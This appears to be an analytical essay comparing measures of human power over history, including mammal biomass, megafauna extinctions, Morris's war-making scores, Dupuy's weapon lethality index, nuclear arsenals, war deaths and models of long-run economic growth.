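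Our World in Data combines several studies into a longer record for land mammals. The last row uses the 2023 census.

| Date | Wild land mammals (million tons) | Humans and domesticated mammals (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | less than 1 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 22 | 1,020 |

The oldest figures come from Barnosky (2008), *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*. Barnosky estimated each large species' population density from its body mass, using the relationship found in living species, and assumed that each species occupied 7 to 9 percent of its continent. He meant the results to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

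The true starting figure may be several times higher. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) assumes 10 tons of large plant-eaters per square kilometer on 62 million square kilometers of open country and 1 ton on another 71 million, or about 700 million tons in total. It also cites an estimate of 800 million tons, which was checked against traces of methane in ancient ice, since grazing animals give off this gas. But many of the densities used to reach the 10-ton figure come from places famous for their herds, such as the Serengeti, so the calculation is open to the same objection as Santini's.

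The total mass of wild land mammals has fallen more than fivefold if it started at 120 million tons and more than thirtyfold if it started at 700 million. By the lower estimate, all land mammals together now weigh nearly nine times as much as they did 100,000 years ago, which means humans and livestock mainly added to the mass of wild mammals. The total has grown only about one and a half times by the higher estimate, so humans and livestock mainly replaced wild mammals. Under both estimates, the wild share of land mammal mass has fallen from almost 100 percent to about 2 percent.

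Much of that fall came before industrialization. By 1850, humans and domesticated mammals already outweighed wild land mammals by 4 to 1, and their combined mass was about 160 kilograms per person. If the mass per person was the same in earlier centuries, they overtook wild land mammals some time between 1000 and 1700. Doughty dates the same change in plant consumption later, to about 1850, perhaps partly because small wild mammals eat more per kilogram than cattle do.

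### The extinction of the largest animals

People began to affect large animals long before they kept any. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a ton or more that lived during the last 130,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The rest, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out, mostly within the last 50,000 years. By Barnosky's count, Australia lost 88 percent of its genera of mammals over 44 kilograms, South America 83 percent, North America 72 percent, Eurasia 35 percent and Africa 21 percent.

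There is strong evidence that people were the main cause of the extinctions of large animals. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated extinctions came around or after the arrival of modern humans: 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, from 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. No single change in climate fits all these dates. Earlier ice ages, some of them colder, caused no similar losses, and many of the lost species could live in a wide range of climates. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared countries across the world and found that the severity of extinction was closely tied to the history of human settlement.

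Spores from fungi that grow on dung provide a separate test, because their abundance in lake mud shows roughly how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. Svenning and colleagues report that in eastern North America the spores declined during a fairly mild period, before the sharp cooling that some researchers blame for the extinctions.

The case for climate is strongest in the far north. Barnosky notes that the first wave of extinctions in Alaska and the Yukon came as the climate cooled, when few if any people lived there. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* found that models that combined human arrival and climate best explained the extinctions on five landmasses. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* similarly argues that no single factor is likely to explain the losses everywhere. In Australia and New Guinea, archaeologists have not yet found a site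 where people killed any of the extinct giants, although the record there is sparse.

Svenning and colleagues argue that climate had little or no effect, and the global comparisons they cite mostly support them. But such comparisons can miss a drought or cold spell that weakened one population before hunters wiped it out. People were probably the main cause of the losses in most places, and climate probably contributed in some. Africa's low losses are harder to explain. The usual explanation is that animals there had adapted to human hunters over a very long time, but Svenning and colleagues concede that nobody knows how they adapted.

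Foragers could have caused these extinctions without killing many animals in any one year, because the largest mammals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 2 percent a year, or 200 animals. It survives if hunters kill 190 a year, but disappears in about 150 years if they kill 210 and in about 55 if they kill 300. Hunters normally kill fewer animals as prey becomes scarce, but people who live mainly on deer and plants can keep killing the occasional mammoth until none are left.

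Foragers used about 5,000 kcal of energy per person a day and had spears, traps and fire. The 4.4 million foragers alive in 10,000 BCE weighed about 0.2 million tons in total, or 1 kilogram of human for every 400 kilograms of other land mammals. Before the extinctions, the human share was even smaller. If people were the main cause of the extinctions, a species with little energy and a tiny share of biomass could still remove many of the strongest animals on several continents. A measure that starts with the Holocene leaves out most of these losses, because those in Australia and many of those in the Americas came earlier.

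The extinctions are much weaker evidence that foragers controlled other species. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, and hunters in South America killed now-extinct species over about 10,000 years. These declines were too slow for any hunter to see, let alone plan. The foragers also lost a source of meat, although farmers later benefited from the plant growth that the animals no longer ate. Foragers could destroy these species but probably could not manage them the way herders later managed cattle.

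### Biomass movement

Biomass doesn't measure most of what technology has added to human power, since a person with a car weighs no more than a forager. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, accounted for some of this by multiplying each species' biomass by the distance it actively travels in a year. Humans weigh about 0.4 billion tons in total and each travel about 10,000 kilometers a year, which gives 4,000 billion ton-kilometers. The estimates for wild land animals are 30 billion ton-kilometers for mammals, 30 billion for birds and 40 billion for insects and other arthropods, so human biomass movement is about 40 times that of all these animals combined.

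The comparison would hold even if the estimates were far off. The researchers' upper limit for all wild land animals is 700 billion ton-kilometers, less than a fifth of the human total. Their estimate for human walking alone is 600 billion ton-kilometers, which is six times the best estimate for wild land animals but below the upper limit.

Human biomass movement has grown about 40-fold since 1850. Human biomass grew 8-fold in that time, so the average distance traveled rose about 5-fold, mostly because of motor vehicles. High-income countries have 16 percent of the world's people but about 30 percent of human movement. Biomass movement therefore reflects differences in wealth and technology that biomass alone does not.

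Biomass movement is still a poor measure of power. Sea animals move about 30,000 billion ton-kilometers a year, more than seven times as much as humans, mainly because fish are so abundant. The figure was 80,000 billion in 1850, and the researchers attribute the decline mostly to fishing and whaling. Fish still rank far above people by this measure, even though people have removed so many of them. Livestock move about 1,000 billion ton-kilometers a year, ten times as much as all wild land animals, but mostly within limits their owners set.

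### Cattle, termites and bacteria

Cattle have a total weight of 420 million tons, compared with 390 million for humans, but people decide when cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, is extinct. Cattle now have the largest total weight of any group of mammals because people want meat and milk, so their weight is a result of human power. Researchers who add livestock to the human side of the comparison are assuming this human control, since the weights alone don't show it.

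Most living matter belongs to organisms with no power over people in this sense. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that plants contain 450 billion tons of carbon, 7,500 times as much as humans, and that bacteria contain about 70 billion, though that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Termites contain about 0.05 billion tons, nearly as much as the 0.06 billion in humans. Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life* puts livestock at 4 percent of animal biomass. Humans and livestock together make up less than a tenth of animal biomass, because fish and arthropods have a much larger total mass. People dominate the usual charts partly because those charts show only mammals.

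That choice is defensible because large land mammals need many of the same resources as people and their herds, especially land and plants. Comparing them shows which species got these resources. But even within this group, biomass can change without any change in power. Human numbers have grown about 6.5-fold since 1850 and human biomass about 8-fold, so the average person seems to have become roughly a fifth heavier. That extra weight raises the human share of biomass but gives people no more control over wild mammals.

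Biomass shares can therefore show that one group has displaced another, and roughly when, but not which group is in control. That also depends on who controls the animals' breeding, food and land, and whether the animals could resist a decision to change their numbers. Cattle cannot limit the number of people, but people could halve the number of cattle within years by breeding fewer.

People also influence wild mammals whose numbers are rising. White-tailed deer have a total mass of 2.7 million tons, more than any other wild land mammal, and have probably benefited from people killing the wolves that hunted them. In Europe, wolf numbers have grown more than 18-fold since the 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater public tolerance. This recovery slightly lowers the human share of mammal biomass, even though it depends on people killing fewer wolves.

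## Destructive capacity

Destructive capacity is the damage a society's armed forces could do, whether or not they do it. It is easily confused with the energy a weapon releases, the ability to defeat a given opponent, and the number of people who die in wars. Figures for biomass and energy capture leave out weapons, even though people used guns, traps and poison to drive wolves out of much of Europe and North America.

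A Soviet bomb test in October 1961 shows how much these quantities can differ. According to Morris, the bomb released as much energy as 50 to 57 million tons of TNT. That was at least 70 times the 700,000 tons that the U.S. Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany between 1942 and 1945. But the air force killed many thousands of people and helped to defeat Germany, while the test took place over the Arctic and did not defeat an enemy. The test added to Soviet destructive capacity only if Soviet forces could carry such a bomb to a target.

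### Morris's war-making scores

Morris defines war-making capacity as the destructive power available to a society. He starts with the number of fighters it can field and adjusts for the range and force of their weapons, the speed and mass of their movements, their defenses, supplies, morale and leadership, and their ability to learn. His scores run back from 250 points in 2000 through a chain of ratios, each based on his own judgment because no formula combines these factors.

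| Year | West | East | Change in the West since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 1 CE | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12-fold rise |
| 700 | 0.04 | 0.11 | fall of two thirds |
| 1500 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3.3-fold rise |
| 1800 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 3.8-fold rise |
| 1900 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 10-fold rise |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 12.50 | 50-fold rise |

The largest step is the 50-fold rise in the twentieth century. Morris called it a guess, but he had good evidence for parts of it. A British army rifle of 1900 fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while the American M16, still in use in 2000, fires 700 to 950. By common estimates, the power of artillery grew twentyfold over the century, and that of antitank fire grew sixtyfold after 1918. The world's largest army grew only two- or threefold, depending on whether one counts reservists. But these figures don't show how to average the changes, or how to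 include aircraft and nuclear weapons, which nobody had in 1900. Morris found a ratio of 100 to 1 equally plausible, and in one passage he wrote of a twentyfold increase.

He also thought the true ratio for the nineteenth century could easily be 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Western war-making capacity would have grown about 8,300-fold since 1 CE with ratios of 100 and 20, or about 1,000-fold with ratios of 25 and 10, instead of 2,100-fold. This is a range of about 10 to 13 doublings, before allowing for errors in the scores for Rome.

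The 25,000-fold growth since 3000 BCE means even less, because the starting score is only a round number. Morris could equally have kept the West at zero until the first known standing army, in Mesopotamia around 2350 BCE. He gives the West 0.01 from 3000 to 2000 BCE, although bronze weapons replaced stone ones and heavy infantry appeared in that period. His earlier zeros mean that armed groups had too little force to register, not that people lived in peace, an idea he regards as disproved.

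Even for 2000, when the evidence is best, specialists disagree widely. The wargame designer James Dunnigan scored each country's combat power on land and at sea. Adding his two scores puts the United States ahead of China by about 3 to 1, and weighting them equally puts it ahead by about 5 to 1. Morris preferred 20 to 1, because the United States had a much larger lead in missiles, aircraft carriers and other complex weapons. He therefore gave the East 12.5 points, whereas Dunnigan's figures would give it 48 to 76.

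### Dupuy's lethality index and explosive yield

Trevor Dupuy, a U.S. Army colonel and military historian, tried to calculate the power of weapons instead of judging it as a whole. He presented his index in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the U.S. Army by a group he directed. *On Lethality* describes the index as one of the first quantitative measures of its kind. It starts from the number of people a weapon could disable in an hour under ideal conditions, and adds credit for range:

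*L* = *r* × *n* × *e* × (1 + √*d*) × *a* × *c*

Here *r* is the number of strikes per hour, *n* the number of people each strike can hit, *e* the chance that a hit disables someone, *d* the effective range in thousands of yards, *a* the accuracy and *c* the reliability. For a longbow, Dupuy assumed 100 arrows an hour, one person per arrow, a 30 percent chance that a hit disables, a range of 250 yards, an accuracy of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.95. The index is therefore 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 34. For tanks and aircraft, he multiplied the index of the weapons on board by the square root of the vehicle's speed and added points for its ability to survive hits.

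| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus, an early gun | 10 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Eighteenth-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| U.S. Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| French 75 mm gun, 1897 | 340,000 |
| U.S. 105 mm howitzer, Second World War | 644,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48.6 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661.5 million |

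The index rises 33-million-fold, or 25 doublings, from the sword to the one-megaton bomb. About 21 of those doublings came after the seventeenth century, when the best cannon in Dupuy's list scored 229. Early guns score lower than bows, which fits Morris's report that some English soldiers around 1500 still wondered whether the longbow was the better weapon.

Much of the later rise depends on Dupuy's assumption that enemy soldiers stand packed together, one to every four square feet. A shell from the howitzer bursts over 6,750 square feet, so he counted it as hitting 1,690 people, and a hundred shells an hour as hitting 169,000. Real soldiers spread out when they face such guns, so the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization proposed that an army whose weapons have a combined index of 100 million should occupy at least 100 square miles. Dupuy's later index corrects for how widely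 troops disperse (Taylor 1997, *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*).

Several of Dupuy's numbers are also arbitrary. He chose the range factor partly by intuition and assumed that one sword stroke in five disables an opponent. For nuclear bombs, he left out range, heat and radiation. If a missile carried the one-megaton bomb 10,000 kilometers, the range factor would multiply its index by more than 100. According to Taylor, Dupuy knew that his scoring was arbitrary but thought this would matter less if he applied it consistently to historical battles. That defense is fair for comparing two armies of the same period, but a growth factor over thousands of years changes whenever the arbitrary numbers do.

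Explosive yield, the energy a bomb releases expressed in tons of TNT, needs no such judgments, but it overstates the growth in damage. Dupuy put the index of one ton of TNT at about 100,000. If the index rose in proportion to energy, a one-megaton bomb would score 100 billion, 150 times the score he gave it. Much of a large bomb's energy goes into destroying the nearest area many times over. The blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of 2/3. A one-megaton bomb has 50 times the energy of a 20-kiloton bomb but destroys only about 13.6 times the area, which is almost exactly the ratio of Dupuy's scores for the two. Yield is also undefined for swords and bows, so it can't measure any growth before gunpowder.

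### Nuclear arsenals

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates a total of 12,187 for January 2026, 83 percent below the peak. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and await dismantling. Armed forces have deployed 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads with missiles and aircraft. The stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, so the total is still falling only because governments are dismantling retired warheads.

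Destructive capacity has probably fallen by much less than 83 percent since 1986. Extra warheads add little once an arsenal can destroy every important target, and the world has only several hundred cities with more than a million people. Even if each stockpiled warhead released just 20 kilotons, their combined yield would equal 195 million tons of TNT, about 280 times the tonnage the Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany. Warheads of different periods are also hard to compare. Kristensen and colleagues describe today's forces as "vastly more capable" than those of the 1950s.

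Morris's estimate of a 50-fold rise in the twentieth century looks low against these figures. By Dupuy's index, a single one-megaton bomb is nearly 2,000 times as lethal as the French 75, the most advanced field gun of 1900. Morris treats nuclear weapons as one part of forces that still depend on soldiers, tanks and ships, so his score is closer to a measure of general fighting strength than of the damage a state could do in a day.

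### Deaths in war

Deaths in war have not grown nearly as fast as the capacity to cause them. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths. DW, the German broadcaster, gives 245,000 from the same research and ranks 2025 as the third-deadliest year since the Cold War. Either figure is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. Attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people, the most since 1994 (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*), while fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

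War deaths have not risen in step with Morris's score, which grew 500-fold between 1800 and 2000. If they had, the toll of 2025 would correspond to only about 500 deaths a year around 1800, fewer than single battles of the Napoleonic Wars killed. Soldiers have adapted to deadlier weapons by spreading out and taking cover, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

It is harder to establish whether war has become less deadly. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the political scientist John Mueller argue that violence has declined, and others point to the "long peace" since the Second World War. *Forecasting* (2020) sides with their critics, including Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who argue that major wars come so far apart that a few quiet decades do not prove a decline. It quotes an earlier author who saw a lasting trend toward peace but had to admit that a new war had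 just ended nearly forty years without one.

The critics are cautious because 80 years without a war on the scale of the Second World War would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed. If such wars break out at random, on average once a century, the chance of a gap that long is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes, then checks whether the real sequence of large wars is unusual among them. There were only five large wars between states from 1940 to 2003, about one every 12.8 years. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists Aaron Clauset's 2018 study of wars between states among those that found no evidence for a long peace. Its own test of wars from 1816 to 2007 also found no decline in their size when it used raw death counts. The paper also cites research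 by Martelloni and colleagues that found a downward trend.

Raw death counts don't account for population growth. The world had about 6.5 times as many people in 2000 as in 1800, so if wars had stayed as large and as frequent as before, each person's risk of dying in one would have fallen by the same factor. Pinker's case is stronger for individual risk than for the number of deaths.

The critics are right that the record is too short to establish a decline in huge wars, but it can't rule one out either. The chance of an 80-year gap is 45 percent if such wars occur once a century on average, and 67 percent if the rate has halved to one every two centuries, so the gap is only weak evidence of a decline. Under both views, war deaths have not kept pace with the destructive power of weapons.

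The risk of catastrophe can also grow while the death rate stays low. Suppose that each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected toll is a million deaths a year, about four times the toll of 2025, but about nine centuries in ten would pass without such a war. Death rates measure the violence people have used, so in ordinary years they give very little indication of how much people could use.

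### Steppe nomads and the Arab conquests

Even a perfect measure of weapons would not be enough to predict who wins. In Dupuy's later models, according to The Dupuy Institute, a side's combat power is *P* = *S* × *V* × CEV. The lethality of its weapons affects only *S*, its force strength. *V* represents conditions such as terrain and surprise, and CEV measures how effectively its troops fight. An army with half its opponent's force strength can equal its combat power if conditions are the same for both and its troops are twice as effective.

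Steppe nomads were often militarily stronger than China, even though they scored very poorly on organization and information technology and fairly poorly on energy capture. Morris thinks they could muster more military power than any farming state around 200 BCE, from 200 to 500 CE and from 800 to 1500. China gained lasting control of the steppes only after 1700, with much better guns. For much of the time before then, ranking these societies by energy per person or by the size of their largest city would have put the weaker military power first.

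Morris's war-making score does better, but partly because he could take the outcomes into account. He gives the strongest nomads about 0.1 points, plus or minus 30 to 40 percent. He prints 1.3 for the Mongols under Genghis Khan, evidently a slip for 0.13, since he calls it roughly twice the score of the earlier Xiongnu nomads. China scores 0.09 in 1200. The Mongol figure seems to rest largely on their victories, so using it to explain those victories would be circular. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization credits Genghis Khan's success to new ideas in organization and tactics and better training and discipline. His opponents usually had more soldiers and similar weapons, so an index based only on weapons would have favored his opponents.

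Morris nevertheless leaves the nomads out of his Eastern series and uses Chinese scores from 200 BCE to 1800, because nomad rulers struggled to turn military strength into political power. The dynasties that lasted came from groups that were only partly nomadic, such as the Manchus. Fully nomadic conquerors apparently found it too hard to adapt to governing a farming empire, though this can be overstated, since the Mongols ruled all of China for almost ninety years. Morris's choice makes a series meant to show military capacity also depend on who could govern.

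The Arab conquests of the seventh century are a harder case for any measure of absolute capacity. The West's score fell from 0.07 in 500 to 0.04 in 600, as populations shrank and governments decayed, and stayed there until 800. That was a third of Rome's score in 1 CE and no higher than the score for 1200 BCE. The series therefore shows no change during one of the largest transfers of power in history, when Arab armies conquered the whole Persian Empire and much of the Byzantine Empire.

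Morris attributes the conquests more to the collapse of the two empires than to Arab strength. Armies of a few tens of thousands were small by Roman standards, but they were enough to defeat opponents who could no longer raise large ones. If he is right, Arab power over others grew mainly because the others weakened. A series that gives one score to a whole region cannot show this, because the victors and the defeated share that score.

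### Nuclear powers, control and deterrence

The United States lost the Vietnam War despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, performed poorly against Vietnam in 1979. Soviet forces left Afghanistan in 1989 without defeating the rebels, and American forces left in 2021 as the Taliban returned to power.

Morris argues that Western powers committed only part of their strength to Korea and Vietnam because their main rival was the Soviet Union. He also cites evidence that American difficulties in Iraq and Afghanistan came at least as much from strategic mistakes as from limits on military capacity. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't account for the difference between defeating an army and pacifying a country. American forces crushed Iraq's regular army in 1991 and again in 2003, then struggled for years to pacify the country.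 Morris himself notes that precise weapons and better information have transformed battles between states but have helped much less with occupation and pacification.

Controlling a place requires different means from destroying it. An air force can destroy a bridge in a single raid from hundreds of kilometers away. Controlling the town beside it requires people there every day who can learn who is hiding weapons, protect residents who cooperate and keep the water running. More bombs help little with this, and destroying the town would also destroy whatever the occupier wanted from it. Guerrillas can even use their enemy's wealth. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization observed in 1964 that guerrillas in Vietnam armed themselves with weapons taken from the Americans.

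Destruction can lead to control when it persuades the survivors to obey. The same organization argued that killing in war matters more for demoralizing the remaining enemies than for removing the ones killed. Japan surrendered in August 1945, within days of two atomic bombings, although historians dispute how much the bombs contributed. Its government could order its forces to stop fighting, and it had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. The Taliban and the Vietnamese guerrillas were far more dispersed, so threatening one capital could not have ended their resistance.

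Deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, lets a state gain from weapons it never fires. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization judged that before 1945 no new weapon had changed the balance of power by its lethality alone, because armies first had to develop effective tactics for using it. It considered nuclear weapons the exception, since their mere existence kept a military balance in Central Europe despite the communist side's far larger ground forces. The nearest earlier case was Hitler's threat to bomb cities in the late 1930s, which helped him take control of Central Europe. Bombing with ordinary explosives proved less decisive in the war that followed than many had feared, so the threat had gained him more than the bombing itself could have.

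Deterrence mostly gives a state power over a single decision, whether others attack it. Two states that can destroy each other cannot safely dictate to each other, and doubling both arsenals would not change that. The threat also has to be believable. It is easy to believe that a government would use nuclear weapons to save itself from conquest, but much harder to believe that it would use them to decide who rules a distant country. The Vietnamese communists kept fighting even though the United States could have quickly destroyed Hanoi.

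## How large and how sudden the growth looks under each measure

Between 1800 and 2000, Western war-making capacity rose 500-fold by Morris's scores, while energy capture per person in the same region rose sixfold. The table compares the main measures and splits their growth at 1800, when fossil fuels supplied a little under a fifth of the leading Western region's energy by Morris's estimate. It also includes gross world product, the value of the world's yearly output of goods and services. "Present" means the latest year with a figure, between 2000 and 2026.

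| Measure | Area covered | Growth factor, 10,000 BCE to 1800 | Growth factor, 1800 to present | Share of doublings before 1800 | Basis of the earliest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | World | 210 | 8.7 | 71 percent | Guess |
| Energy use per person | World | 2 | 5.2 | 30 percent | Guess |
| Total energy use | World | 430 | 45 | 61 percent | Guess |
| Gross world product | World | 460 (to 1820) | 99 | 57 percent | Guessed population, assumed income |
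| Energy capture per person | Leading region, West | 7.6 | 6.1 | 53 percent | Archaeology and comparison |
| Social development index | Leading region, West | 9 | 18 | 44 percent | Energy alone |
| War-making capacity | Leading region, West | – (50 from 3000 BCE) | 500 | 39 percent from 3000 BCE | Round number |
| Dupuy's index for the deadliest weapon | Single weapons | – (200 from the sword) | 170,000 | 31 percent from the sword | Partly arbitrary formula |
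| Mass of humans and domesticated mammals | World | 1,000 (to 1850) | 5.5 | 80 percent | Guessed population |
| That mass relative to wild land mammals | World | 1,600 (to 1850) | 12 | 75 percent | Guess |
| Human share of plant growth (HANPP) | World | – | 1.9 (since 1910) | – | Unknown, because of foragers' fires |

The two mammal rows would look very different if they showed humans and domesticated mammals as a share of land mammal mass. That share was about a quarter of 1 percent in 10,000 BCE, 80 percent in 1850 and 98 percent today. It has grown only 1.2-fold since 1850 because it was already near its limit of 100 percent, but the mass of humans and domesticated mammals relative to wild land mammals has grown 12-fold.

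### Absolute increases and doublings

The same series can support opposite accounts of when growth happened. The next table shows this for Morris's energy capture per person and for his war-making scores, which first exceed zero in 3000 BCE.

| | Energy, 10,000 BCE to 1800 | Energy, 1800 to 2000 | War-making, 3000 BCE to 1800 | War-making, 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last values | 5,000 to 38,000 kcal | 38,000 to 230,000 kcal | 0.01 to 0.50 points | 0.50 to 250 points |
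| Increase | 33,000 | 192,000 | 0.49 | 249.50 |
| Share of the whole increase | 15 percent | 85 percent | 0.2 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Growth factor | 7.6 | 6.05 | 50 | 500 |
| Doublings | 2.93 | 2.60 | 5.64 | 8.97 |
| Share of all doublings | 53 percent | 47 percent | 39 percent | 61 percent |
| Years per doubling | 4,000 | 77 | 850 | 22 |

Energy use per person in the leading region rose by 225,000 kcal, or 5.5 doublings. About 85 percent of the increase in kcal came after 1800, but slightly more than half of the doublings came before. The increase in kcal is the better guide to how much more fuel a modern society burns than any earlier one. The number of doublings is the better guide to how far people had already come from foraging when they began to use coal on a large scale.

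Energy capture doubled 2.9 times in the almost 12,000 years before 1800 and 2.6 times in the 200 years after, so it grew about fifty times faster in the later period. Growth was only slightly faster in the twentieth century, when energy capture rose 2.5-fold, than in the nineteenth, when it rose 2.4-fold. The twentieth century looks far more dramatic on a chart with a linear scale because it added 138,000 kcal, compared with 54,000 in the nineteenth.

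In the leading region, half the doublings in energy use came before 1800. For the world average, the share depends on the estimate used for the early nineteenth century. With Malanima's figure of 10,000 kcal, only 1.0 of 3.4 doublings came before 1800. With Court's figure of 17,000 kcal, 1.8 of them did, or just over half. Whether average energy use grew mostly before or after industrialization therefore comes down to how much firewood people burned around 1820.

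For war-making, the share of doublings that falls after 1800 depends on a number Morris chose for convenience. If he had given the West 0.001 points in 3000 BCE instead of 0.01, exactly half of the doublings would fall after 1800. If the count starts from Rome's score in 1 CE, 81 percent do. The timing of the absolute increase depends much less on the starting score, since more than 99 percent of the increase falls in the last two centuries for any early score below 1 point.

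### More people or more energy per person

The doublings of total energy use divide between population and energy use per person as follows.

| | 10,000 BCE to 1800 | 1800 to present |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.7 doublings | 3.1 doublings |
| Energy use per person | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Total energy use | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Population's share | 89 percent | 57 percent |

Population growth accounts for almost all of the increase in humanity's energy use before 1800 and more than half of the doublings in energy use since then. The earlier share depends very little on the estimated number of foragers. If only 1 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, it would be 91 percent. With Court's firewood figure, population's share is 81 percent before 1800 and 66 percent after it.

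The absolute increase in world energy use can't be split cleanly between population growth and higher use per person. World energy use rose from about 460 gigawatts in 1800 to 20,500 today. If use per person had stayed at its 1800 level, population growth would have added about 3,500 gigawatts. If population had stayed at its 1800 level, higher use per person would have added about 1,900. The remaining 14,600 gigawatts, nearly three quarters of the increase, were added only because population and use per person both grew.

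### How economists estimate ancient output

Researchers have most often used gross world product to model long-run growth. In principle it counts everything people buy or make for themselves, at prices adjusted for inflation and for differences between countries. But no prices or records of production exist for most of the Holocene. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started with the population in 10,000 BCE, about 4 million, and assumed that each person lived on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gives a world product of $1.6 billion.

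For later dates, Roodman used Maddison's estimates of average income: $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Between dates with an income figure, he assumed that income changed in step with population, both on a logarithmic scale. For example, the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 50 million in 1000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE. About two thirds of the doublings in that period had happened by 1000 BCE, so this method puts income then about two thirds of the way from $400 to $467, at about $444, and world product at about $22 billion.

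This rule can go wrong when population falls. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because the population fell.

World product reached $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. By 1820, average income had not quite doubled from its assumed starting level, so population growth accounted for about nine tenths of the doublings in world product, almost the same share as for energy. By 2019, average income was about $9,500. De Long's earlier series inferred income from population growth and also multiplied the growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new and better goods. Roodman left this adjustment out because goods had also improved before 1800, by an amount he could not measure. With the adjustment, world product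 would have grown about 400-fold since 1820 instead of 99-fold.

### Three models of long-run growth

The simplest model says that growth speeds up because there are more people to have ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed that better technology soon leads to more people instead of richer ones, because population grows until income is back at subsistence. If *P* is population and *c* is a constant, these assumptions give

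growth rate of *P* = *c* × *P*

Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and 125, and the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such an equation to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted an infinite population for Friday, November 13, 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Kremer expected such a slowdown because people tend to have fewer children once they become rich enough.

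Kremer also tested the idea by comparing regions instead of growth over time. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them.

| Region | Land (million square kilometers) | People per square kilometer, about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
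| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

According to Kremer, the four places ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on guesses about the population in 10,000 BCE. But it is only one ranking of four places, and larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the population densities less well than the order. When Kremer set its constant to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

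A second model replaces steady acceleration with a few periods of constant growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world product *Y* at time *t* as a sum of terms that each double at a fixed interval:

*Y* = *a*₁ × 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *a*₂ × 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …

Here *a* is the starting size of each term and *T* is its doubling time. A term that starts very small but doubles quickly has no visible effect for a long time and then overtakes the others. In Hanson's preferred version, which allows smoother transitions than a plain sum, hunting doubles world product every 224,000 years, farming every 909 years and industry every 6.3 years. Farming becomes the largest term around 4900 BCE and industry only in 2020.

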